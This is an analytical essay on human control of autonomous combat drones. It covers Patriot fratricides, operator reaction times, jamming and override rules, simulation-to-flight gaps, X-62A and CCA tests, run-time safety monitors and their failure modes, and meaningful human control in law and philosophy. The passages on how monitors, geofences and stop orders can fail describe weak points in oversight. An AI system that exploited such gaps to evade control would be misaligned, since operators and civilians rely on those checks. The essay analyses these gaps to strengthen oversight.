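The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, which had probably lost power, and got no reply. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing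 flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have made them doubt the display, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry listed this as a contributory factor, along with classification criteria that were far too broad and training that neglected false alarms. The American investigation found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

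Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains how this safeguard failed. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

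Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Adding more people provides little protection if they all rely on the same faulty data.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out that real threats were rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Two of its 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that always trusted the system would have been right nine times out of 11, so experience would have given the crew little reason to doubt it.

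The board recommended more operator oversight and control. An Army Research Laboratory team had already recommended this, along with more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Ding (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to the accidents. The two explanations are compatible, since a better crew might have caught the Tornado error and tighter classification criteria might have prevented it.

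### A time budget

Suppose an armed drone will fire unless its operator objects. The objection takes time at every stage:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects and classifies a target | 2 seconds | Assumption |
| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 1 second | Assumption |
| The operator works out what it shows | 10 seconds | The longer limit in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment |
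| The operator decides and presses the button | 2 seconds | Assumption |
| The order reaches the drone and takes effect | 1 second | Assumption |
| **Total** | **16 seconds** | |

The Patriot crew's minute is almost four times the 16 seconds an operator would need. In Fu and Yang's simulation, an intruder and a hostile patrol drone flying straight at each other would close at 40 metres per second. They would cover the 700 metres between the patrol drone's detection and attack ranges in 17.5 seconds, leaving its operator 1.5 seconds to spare. Two jets approaching head-on at 300 metres per second each would close a 9.6 km gap in 16 seconds, so the operator would need a warning when the jets were at least that far apart.

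Small delays can easily use up a margin of 1.5 seconds. An operator who first has to deal with an alert from another drone would be too late. An order might also arrive too late if it passes through a policy like the Brazilian one, which holds each command for about five seconds. A switch that acts directly on the weapon avoids that wait.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the Tornado case, the crew had a minute to decide, but the information they needed wasn't on their screen.

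### When someone jams the link

When jamming blocks a stop order, the drone's response depends on how its designers programmed it to act without a signal. If a human is in the loop, the drone holds fire because jamming also blocks approvals, whereas with a human on the loop, jamming removes the operator's oversight without anyone deciding to remove it.

Designers can avoid this by making permission expire. The operator's station renews it every few seconds, and the weapons lock if the renewals stop. With a ten-second limit, a drone could still start an attack up to ten seconds after jamming begins. This fail-safe abort also lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming the link, so commanders who face the most jamming have the strongest reason to want drones that continue without the operator.

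The Tornado case shows the danger of treating a lack of response as a reason to fire. The Patriot system counted the missing transponder reply as one sign that the aircraft was hostile.

### When the machine stops and the operator wants to continue

Researchers have paid much less attention to the reverse case, where the drone aborts but its operator thinks it should continue. Airliners offer a partial comparison. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, contrasts Airbus, whose software sets limits that pilots can't exceed, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. Both approaches have worked well when the company applied them consistently and explained them to pilots. In the Boeing 737 Max, pilots could override a new stability system, but Boeing hadn't explained it properly, and two crashes killed 346 people. Operators therefore need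 to understand what the machine is doing to use an override well. The comparison is weaker on incentives, because a pilot who wrongly overrides a limit may die in the crash, while a drone operator's mistake mostly endangers other people.

The main argument for allowing an override is that machines abort for bad reasons. The Swiss aircraft sometimes fled even when they heavily outnumbered the enemy. An operator may also know that the mission matters more than the reward function reflects, and a commander should decide whether to risk an aircraft.

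The main argument against relying on human operators is that people under stress reject correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. Ding lists this among accidents in which software development choices were central, so the crew may not deserve all the blame.

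People may be especially ready to dismiss a drone's decision to abort if the drone made it for ethical reasons. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

Whether an override helps depends on how accurate the operator is compared with the drone. Suppose a drone aborts 100 attacks on legal grounds, 80 of them correctly, and the operator judges each case correctly 75% of the time, slightly better than Holbrook and colleagues' participants did before they heard any advice. The operator would restore 15 lawful attacks but also allow 20 unlawful ones. Without an override, 20 lawful attacks would be lost, though the drone could try some of them again later. If the operator has information that the drone lacks, an override could easily do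 more good than harm.

A single rule for every abort would therefore be a mistake. The following rules seem reasonable:

| Kind of abort | Who may override it | Who answers for the override |
|---|---|---|
| Survival abort | The operator | The operator, if the aircraft is lost |
| Legal abort | Someone with authority and new information about the target | The person who lets the attack resume |
| Stop order | The person who gave it, or a superior | Whoever lifts the order |
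| Fail-safe abort | The operator, unless the fault affects control or aiming | The operator, provided the drone reported the fault accurately |

If nobody can override an abort, responsibility for a mistaken abort falls on the engineers who wrote the rule and the commander who chose to use the system. An override makes responsibility easier to trace when an operator uses it. But an operator who lets the drone turn back may have to explain the failed mission to superiors, and expecting this gives the operator a reason to override the abort.

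Something similar happened after the F/A-18 shootdown, except that the officer had failed to stop an attack rather than to resume one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Operators who have a button to intervene can be blamed even if they have no realistic chance to use it well.

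### Explanations, training and slower procedures

Explanations of a machine's output don't always help people supervise it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs make people check the output for themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An abort message that names the rule and shows the image that triggered it would at least give the operator something to check.

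The evidence for training is better, but none of it shows cause and effect. The cadets' results are encouraging. CSET notes that critics blamed Patriot training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, concluded that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. Practice with a machine that rarely fails may even be harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that drills should include false alarms, which the British inquiry found lacking.

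Handing the task back to a person doesn't immediately undo the machine's influence. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but deliberation may not be enough for targeting. Participants in the drone experiments had already given an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed.

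Slowing down seems to help when new information arrives during the delay. A pause would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. The standby rule that followed added a step without giving anyone better information, and it didn't save the F/A-18. Delay is also more dangerous in some wars than in others. The Defense Science Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that waits may be hit. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days in Iraq, so its crews could usually have waited safely.

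## Do results from the simulator hold in real aircraft?

Policies trained in simulators have controlled real fighter jets since December 2022, so at least some of what they learn carries over to flight. There is much less public evidence on whether they would abort a mission at the right moment. That decision depends on details of the aircraft, its sensors and its enemies that simulators often simplify.

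### How the gap affects an abort

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real conditions the simulation gap. Dantas and colleagues argue that the closer the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are to real ones, the more of what a policy has learned will carry over to real aircraft. The table lists plausible but unmeasured ways that four common simplifications could make an abort go wrong.

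| Simplification | Abort too early | Abort too late | No abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics | The real aircraft turns more tightly than the simulated one, so the policy leaves too much room | The real aircraft turns more widely, so the policy leaves too little | Simulated fuel never runs out, so the policy never learns to go home for more |
| Perfect information | The policy trusts an old report of a missile site that has since moved away | Real sensors detect the enemy later than the simulator reported it | Real sensors miss the enemy altogether |
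| Predictable opponents | Simulated enemies always attack at close range, so the policy flees from a bluff | A real enemy holds its fire until the drone is close | A real enemy has a weapon that the simulated one never used |
| Sensor noise left out | A false warning triggers a retreat | The policy waits for more readings to confirm a real warning | Noise hides the warning |

Small errors in the simulator's physics can matter a lot. An aircraft in a level turn has a turning radius of V² / (g tan φ), where V is its speed, φ is its bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a 60° bank, the radius is about 2.4 km. If the simulator let the aircraft bank at 75°, the radius would be only 1.1 km. A policy trained there could start its turn about six seconds too late in the real aircraft.

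With noisy sensors, a drone must either abort on more false alarms or respond later to real threats. Suppose a drone checks for threats once a second on a ten-minute flight, and each reading has a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm. If it turns back at the first alarm, it will abandon about 45% of its flights needlessly. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces this to about 0.06% if the errors are independent, but delays every justified abort by at least a second.

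*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), by an Air Force test pilot, simulated an F-16 crossing an area with missile sites, using a map of their positions. With a correct map, the aircraft reached its goal reliably. With an outdated one, it sometimes flew into a missile's range because its forward sensor hadn't found the site's new position. A conventional autopilot flew the aircraft, so any policy relying on the same map could make the same mistake, however well it had learned to fly.

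### Learned policies in flight

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes its first flights under learned control, in December 2022, as part of the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. ACE followed the AlphaDogfight Trials, and four teams supplied different algorithms. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports 21 test flights.

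In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Pentagon had not disclosed who won when DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force Secretary, said of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but the article gives no scores.

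These flights tested the software under real physics but still gave it much of the perfect information it had in the simulator. Search explains that the opposing aircraft sent its own data to the X-62A's software, as fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, which other software has to interpret first. As of May 2025, the X-62A had not faced jamming or an opponent that did not share its position.

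The X-62A has begun to receive sensors for tracking other aircraft. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, links to a report that the X-62A has used an infrared search-and-track pod to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy. The Air Force has also hired Raytheon to fit the X-62A with a radar, according to The Aviationist (2026).

Shield AI, one of the companies involved, acknowledges in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight did not match one-to-one. Pilots found that its software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, much as the AlphaDogfight winner had. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to range, and engineers added that limit to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The reported mismatch is more convincing than the reported improvement, because a company has little reason to invent a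 fault in its own product.

Lockheed Martin has flown missile-evasion software on the X-62A. This is the published flight test closest to a survival abort, although it didn't test abandoning a mission. The company says its engineers adjusted the simulation to match the aircraft's behaviour in flight, and tested software updates within hours.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between AI and human control. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, but the pilot supervises the flying, not an attack. The announcement covers control of the aircraft and includes no combat results. James Valpiani, the outgoing program manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

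Saab announced in November 2026 that its own agents had controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours and that, by Saab's own assessment, the trials validated their capability in real flight. The article supports the claim that the agents flew the aircraft, but it doesn't show that they fought well, because it gives no number of flights, description of the opponents or results.

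These systems have been tested less in combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine by September 2026 and longer-range combat as the next step. At longer range, a policy depends much more on its sensors, which the early X-62A flights did not test.

### Who fired the missiles?

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in a test announced in July 2026, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired one in November. Each fired at a "digital target", a simulated aircraft in empty airspace over the Mojave Desert.

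In the first test, according to Anduril, its Lattice software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the drone to engage it, and the drone fired. In this account, quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril doesn't identify any part of the software as learned. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the drones' autonomy software, so the version that flew in July may not be the one that enters service. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) doesn't name the software used in the November test.

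A drone described as "semi-autonomous" may not use learned software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, Anduril used the term for the YFQ-44A's first flight in October 2025 to mean that nobody was flying the drone with a stick and throttle. Conventional autopilots can also fly a drone that way. The missile tests are therefore evidence that an uncrewed jet can fire on command, but not that a learned policy can fight.

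The evidence on authorisation is clearer. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". It doesn't explain how long the sequence takes or whether the operator can cancel the launch partway through, which would determine whether a late stop order works.

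Before the November shot, the Air Force checked that the YFQ-42A carried out operators' commands precisely, according to a release quoted by Rogoway. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether those commands included an order to hold fire. A shot at a digital target also can't show whether the drone would recognise a real aircraft. Australia's MQ-28 came closer to testing this in December 2025, when it hit a real target drone with an AIM-120.

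Both American drones are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force has promised only "limited details" afterwards. A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert earlier that year, which grounded the type for about a month. Breaking Defense doesn't give the cause, so the crash isn't evidence for or against the autonomy software.

### Fail-safes around the policy

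Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI, and automatic safety trips cut it off when the aircraft reached preset limits. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven", but that every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That rating depended on these protections, so it would not apply to the same agents in a drone without them.

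Even a pilot on board has little time to react in a close pass. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the two aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds.

A run-time monitor can react faster. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers set limits, such as a minimum altitude or a boundary on the map.
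2. They choose a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees.
3. During flight, the monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre now, and calculates how close it would come to any limit.
4. As that margin shrinks, the monitor takes more control from the pilot or policy.

A geographic limit, or geofence, works only if the monitor acts early enough and has an accurate position for the aircraft. At 200 metres per second and a 60° bank, an aircraft heading straight for the boundary has to start turning at least 2.4 km away. Without GPS, it may rely on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After two hours at that rate, the drone's estimated position could be off by about 3 km, and it could cross the boundary while the monitor still shows a safe margin.

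Lost-link behaviour is what a drone is preset to do when it loses the operator's signal, typically circling while it tries to reconnect and then flying home. The plan also has to lock the weapons, because the drone could otherwise attack something on the way. Jamming may affect GPS as well as the radio link, so the drone might have to find its way home with a growing position error. Engineers therefore need to test the loss of GPS and the radio link together.

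Some faults don't breach any altitude or map limit. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked three specialists whether their systems could detect conditions unlike those in training. One would measure how far each new observation was from the training data and raise an alert if it was too far. Another, who worked on drone routes and battery use, did not have a complete answer. An alert for unfamiliar observations could trigger a fail-safe abort, but it could miss wrong information that looks normal, such as an outdated map.

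### When the monitor and the policy disagree

Older monitors switch control completely. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for instance, predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The monitor that Singletary and colleagues tested blends the two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × policy's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose the policy orders a roll of 30 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup orders 10 degrees per second away from it. When λ is 0.2, the aircraft rolls towards the boundary at 22 degrees per second. When λ is 0.8, it rolls away at 2 degrees per second, even though the policy hasn't changed its order.

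In the flight tests, a human pilot took the policy's place and tried to break the limits. The monitor kept the aircraft above its altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace in all 14 tests, over five flights. In one test, the aircraft flew alongside the boundary for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to roll towards it.

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the monitor. Giving the monitor more authority would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. The monitor also stepped in earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. However, the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the monitor limited the command and the real controls overshot it. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which the monitor was not programmed to prevent.

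A blended monitor can prevent a breach without ending the mission. If a policy's goal lies beyond the boundary, the drone might fly along the boundary until it runs low on fuel. To make it abort, designers need another rule, such as sending the drone home if the monitor has held most of the control for 30 seconds.

A monitor can also block a justified abort. If a drone is fleeing a missile and the quickest way out crosses a geofence, the monitor would turn it back towards the danger. That may be right if the boundary protects an airliner route or a neutral country, but wrong if it only marks the edge of a training range. Designers have to rank these limits before the flight, because neither the policy nor the monitor has information about why each boundary exists.

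*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a monitor over a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A, but that controller had learned only to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. A combat policy is more likely to push against the limits, and it may respond badly when the monitor overrides its commands. Training the policy with the monitor on would help, but it might come to depend on the monitor, as policies trained with action masks came to depend on the masks.

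### What clean flights can prove

If a policy fails on a fraction p of flights, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the flights are independent. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Any higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
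|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Air Force guidance cited by Search defines a high likelihood of risk as one in 10, a medium one as one in 10,000 and a negligible one as one in 10 million. Twenty-one clean flights would not rule out a high likelihood. Showing that the likelihood is no higher than medium would take 30,000 clean flights, or 82 years at one a day.

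The X-62A's record is also weaker evidence than 21 flights of one policy without a failure. Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but that doesn't cover the other flights or the automatic trips. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. If one version flew five times without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 45%. There have certainly been more AI flights since then. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes one in May 2024 with Kendall on board. But later flights with different software don't add to the count for an earlier version.

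After retraining an agent, engineers have to start gathering evidence again unless they have grounds to believe that the change didn't affect the behaviour they tested. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory praised the X-62A because teams can update their agents and fly them again within hours. This is a good way to find and fix faults, but it leaves little time to gather evidence on any one version.

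The bound on the failure rate also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A million simulated episodes without a failure would put the rate below about 3 in a million in that simulator. If the simulated missiles are slower than real ones, every episode has the same error, and running more episodes won't reveal it. An enemy who looks for the policy's weaknesses will create conditions that random testing rarely produces.

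How much a test shows about aborts depends on how often the aircraft had a reason to abort. If a policy completes 1,000 flights and only ten call for an abort, ten correct aborts leave an upper bound of 26% on the rate of missed aborts. Testers can lower this bound by staging faults, stop orders and hopeless fights. They can run thousands of these tests in a simulator, then repeat a smaller number in flight to check the simulator's results.

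Monitors make low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Suppose a policy heads for a forbidden area on at most one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it at most once in 100 attempts. The aircraft would then enter the area on no more than one flight in 10,000. Testers could support each of the two figures with about 300 trials without a failure, instead of 30,000 for the whole system, although every trial of the monitor would have to be a real attempt to cross the boundary. Multiplying the two rates works only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does, and a navigation error could cause both to fail at once.

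## What would meaningful human control require?

Tests and run-time monitors can show that a drone will probably stay within set limits. People still have to choose those limits, decide when to send the drone, and answer for what it does. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the influence and understanding they would need to do this, although governments disagree about what it involves.

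The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group replied that this promise meant little unless the government explained what kind of control it meant. It called for meaningful control over each attack. In a later paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) gave an example of control that isn't meaningful, in which a person presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation.

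The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control what they do if they would act differently given a good enough reason and if the decision is their own. The version for machines has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means that at least one of those people understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for what it does.

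Neither condition requires a person at the controls. An operator who approves every strike without understanding any of them would fail both.

### Two drones and two buses

Suppose the same learned policy controls two identical drones. Each drone's mission is to destroy a missile launcher on a country road, but a bus full of evacuees has just stopped beside each launcher. An attack would clearly cause excessive civilian harm, so both drones should abort. The policy receives the launcher's position and any warning that an enemy radar is tracking the drone, but no information about other vehicles.

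The first drone receives a radar warning and flies home. The second receives no warning, so it fires and kills the passengers. An operator supervises both drones and could have ordered either to stop.

The first drone did the right thing, but for a reason that had nothing to do with the passengers. Tracking depends on what the policy would have done if the facts had been different:

| | No radar warning | Radar warning |
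|---|---|---|
| **No bus** | Fires | Turns back |
| **Bus beside the launcher** | Fires (second drone) | Turns back (first drone) |

The policy's choice depends on the radar warning and not on the bus, so it tracks the designers' wish to keep the aircraft but not the passengers' safety, even on the flight where they survived. A simple count of correct aborts would record the first flight as a success. To find the fault, engineers would have to rerun the flight in a simulator and change one fact at a time.

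Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine. If the operator had noticed the second bus and stopped the attack, the system would have responded to the bus even though the policy could not. So the policy doesn't have to respond to every reason, as long as another part of the system does in time.

Their account leaves a difficult question about whose reasons count. A commander might want the launcher destroyed whatever the harm to bystanders, and a drone that tracked this wish would fire. The theory avoids that result by counting only *relevant moral* reasons, but somebody has to decide which those are. The law of war settles easier cases such as this one, but not how much risk to the aircraft a commander should accept to save a mission.

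### Control at each stage

People make decisions about the two drones long before the flights and for some time afterwards. The table applies both conditions to each stage.

| Stage | What tracking the passengers' safety requires | What tracing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reward | Hitting a launcher beside a bus scores worse than turning back | An engineer can explain what the policy will risk for a hit |
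| Choosing observations | The drone detects nearby vehicles and passes this to the policy or a monitor | The engineer tells the commander what the policy can't observe |
| Setting mission limits | The commander picks roads and hours with little civilian traffic | The commander understands what might change during the flight |
| Authorising | The person approving the strike checks a current picture of the road | That person knows how old the picture is and what it leaves out |
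| Supervising | The operator's screen shows the bus | The operator knows the system's typical errors and isn't watching too many drones |
| Stopping | The order reaches the weapon before it fires | Somebody has clear authority to give the order |
| Reviewing | Investigators test whether the bus made any difference | A named person has to act on the findings before the next flight |

Control at one stage can partly make up for weaknesses at another. A commander who knows that the policy ignores buses can restrict it to roads inside a closed military area. An operator with a good picture and enough time can compensate for a gap in the policy's observations, although the experiments and accidents above suggest that people often fail at this. A penalty in the reward can't compensate for such a gap, as the example of the truck and the ambulance showed.

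Review may be the most neglected stage when a drone aborts, because most organisations investigate a strike that kills civilians but have much less reason to investigate a drone that comes home undamaged. If the first drone flew a day before the second, its flight gave the air force a warning without anyone being killed. An investigator who asked why it turned back would have found the radar warning, noticed the bus in the recorded images, and discovered that the policy had no information about the bus.

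### Who answers for the passengers?

In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines undermine the usual grounds for blame. People are normally held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine learns its own rules, its makers and users can no longer fully predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is no one else to blame.

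The second drone could produce such a gap even if its behavior were easy to explain, because the engineer, the commander and the operator each have a reasonable excuse. The engineer knew that the policy ignored other vehicles but didn't expect anyone to send the drone down a road full of evacuees. The commander knew about the evacuees but assumed that the drone would notice a bus. The operator saw the bus only four seconds before the drone fired, which was too late to stop it.

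The tracing condition is meant to prevent this before the flight. If the engineer had told the commander what the policy couldn't observe, the commander would have known enough to answer for sending the drone. The condition also covers people who were in a position to understand, so a commander who received the warning but didn't read it can't use ignorance as an excuse.

*Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of meaningful control. For a drone, this would presumably mean knowing what it does under which conditions. A commander doesn't need to follow the arithmetic inside a neural network, but even functional understanding is harder to achieve with a learned policy than with an ordinary missile. The Swiss researchers who trained simulated fighters couldn't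 say for certain why some of them fled from battles they were winning.

The gap concerns individuals more than governments. A state already answers for what its armed forces do, and owes reparation for an unlawful attack whether or not any soldier is to blame. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, adds that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command. This rule guarantees that somebody is responsible, but not that it is the right person. If applied carelessly, it would place responsibility on the operator who had four seconds to decide.

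Aborts raise the same problem. Suppose the launcher that the first drone spared destroys a hospital the next day. The drone retreated because of the value an engineer had put on it, perhaps years earlier. If nobody told the commander that value, nobody responsible for the mission decided that the drone was worth more than the launcher.

### Control mainly in design and command

Several governments hold that people exercise most of their control before an attack begins. The UN's expert group debated this in September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Israel's delegate argues that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision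 to activate it, without supervising it continuously. The British delegate warns that focusing on a single point in a weapon's life would miss other important controls.

There are good reasons for this view. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell once they have fired it, and the law has never required them to be able to. They control it by choosing the target, the time and the ammunition. Engineers and planners also have weeks to think about a problem that an operator must solve in seconds, and they can test their answers. Requiring live supervision might do little more than ensure that there is someone to blame if something goes wrong.

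But a gunner can predict where a shell will land within a minute or so of firing, and a drone may search for an hour. The longer it flies, the more likely it is that the commander's information is out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles reach the launcher's stretch of road at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the commander's last look is

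1 − e^(−rt)

With an average of two vehicles an hour, the chance that at least one has arrived is 18% after six minutes and 86% after an hour. On a remote road with one vehicle every ten hours, it is about 10% after an hour. Advance control can therefore work well for a short mission in an empty place, provided the commander knows that it is empty, but it would have protected the evacuees poorly.

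### Control over each attack

Article 36 originally demanded human control over individual attacks, and several states still want something close to that. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), describes a definition that Pakistan gave the expert group in 2025. Under that definition, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, halting one in progress, or changing its target or method.

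The argument for this view is that whether harm is legally excessive depends on who is on the road at the time of the attack, so a judgement made in a design office or at a morning briefing can't fully settle it. Only somebody with current information could have noticed the second bus. A stop order also matters on this view, because an operator who concludes that an attack is unlawful but can't halt it doesn't control it.

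Singapore's delegate objected in September to wording that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because it seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and to be impossible in air defence, where threats leave only seconds to respond. The objection is serious for a ship under missile attack but much weaker for a drone looking for a launcher on a road, which can usually circle while it waits for an answer. A rule could treat the two cases differently, but an exception for air defence would carry risks, because the Patriot shootdowns happened in air defence.

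The ICRC's delegate took a position between the two camps, arguing that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. They might do this by keeping the mission short and on an empty road, or by having an operator check the target. Bangladesh accepted that control might be indirect but warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

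### A ban on systems that target people

The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them.

The difficulty of recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers is one of the ICRC's reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It gives two others that would still apply with better sensors. Police and security forces might acquire such weapons, and human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify the weapons. A ban would also help inspectors, who would find it easier to establish that a weapon has no target profile for people than to measure whether its operators exercise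 enough judgement.

Opponents of a ban can reply that some places contain only combatants, and that a machine there might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. A ban would rule out such a weapon even if tests showed that it harmed fewer civilians. It also wouldn't apply to the two drones, because their target profile is a missile launcher, so the passengers would still die as bystanders.

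The ICRC therefore proposes a second rule that would restrict weapons aimed at objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are military only through their current use, such as a borrowed civilian bus. The rule would stop a drone from targeting the evacuees' bus, but it would still permit an attack on the launcher beside it, because a launcher is military by nature. Protecting the passengers would also require limits on time and place, an up-to-date picture, or a working stop order.

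### Is existing law enough?

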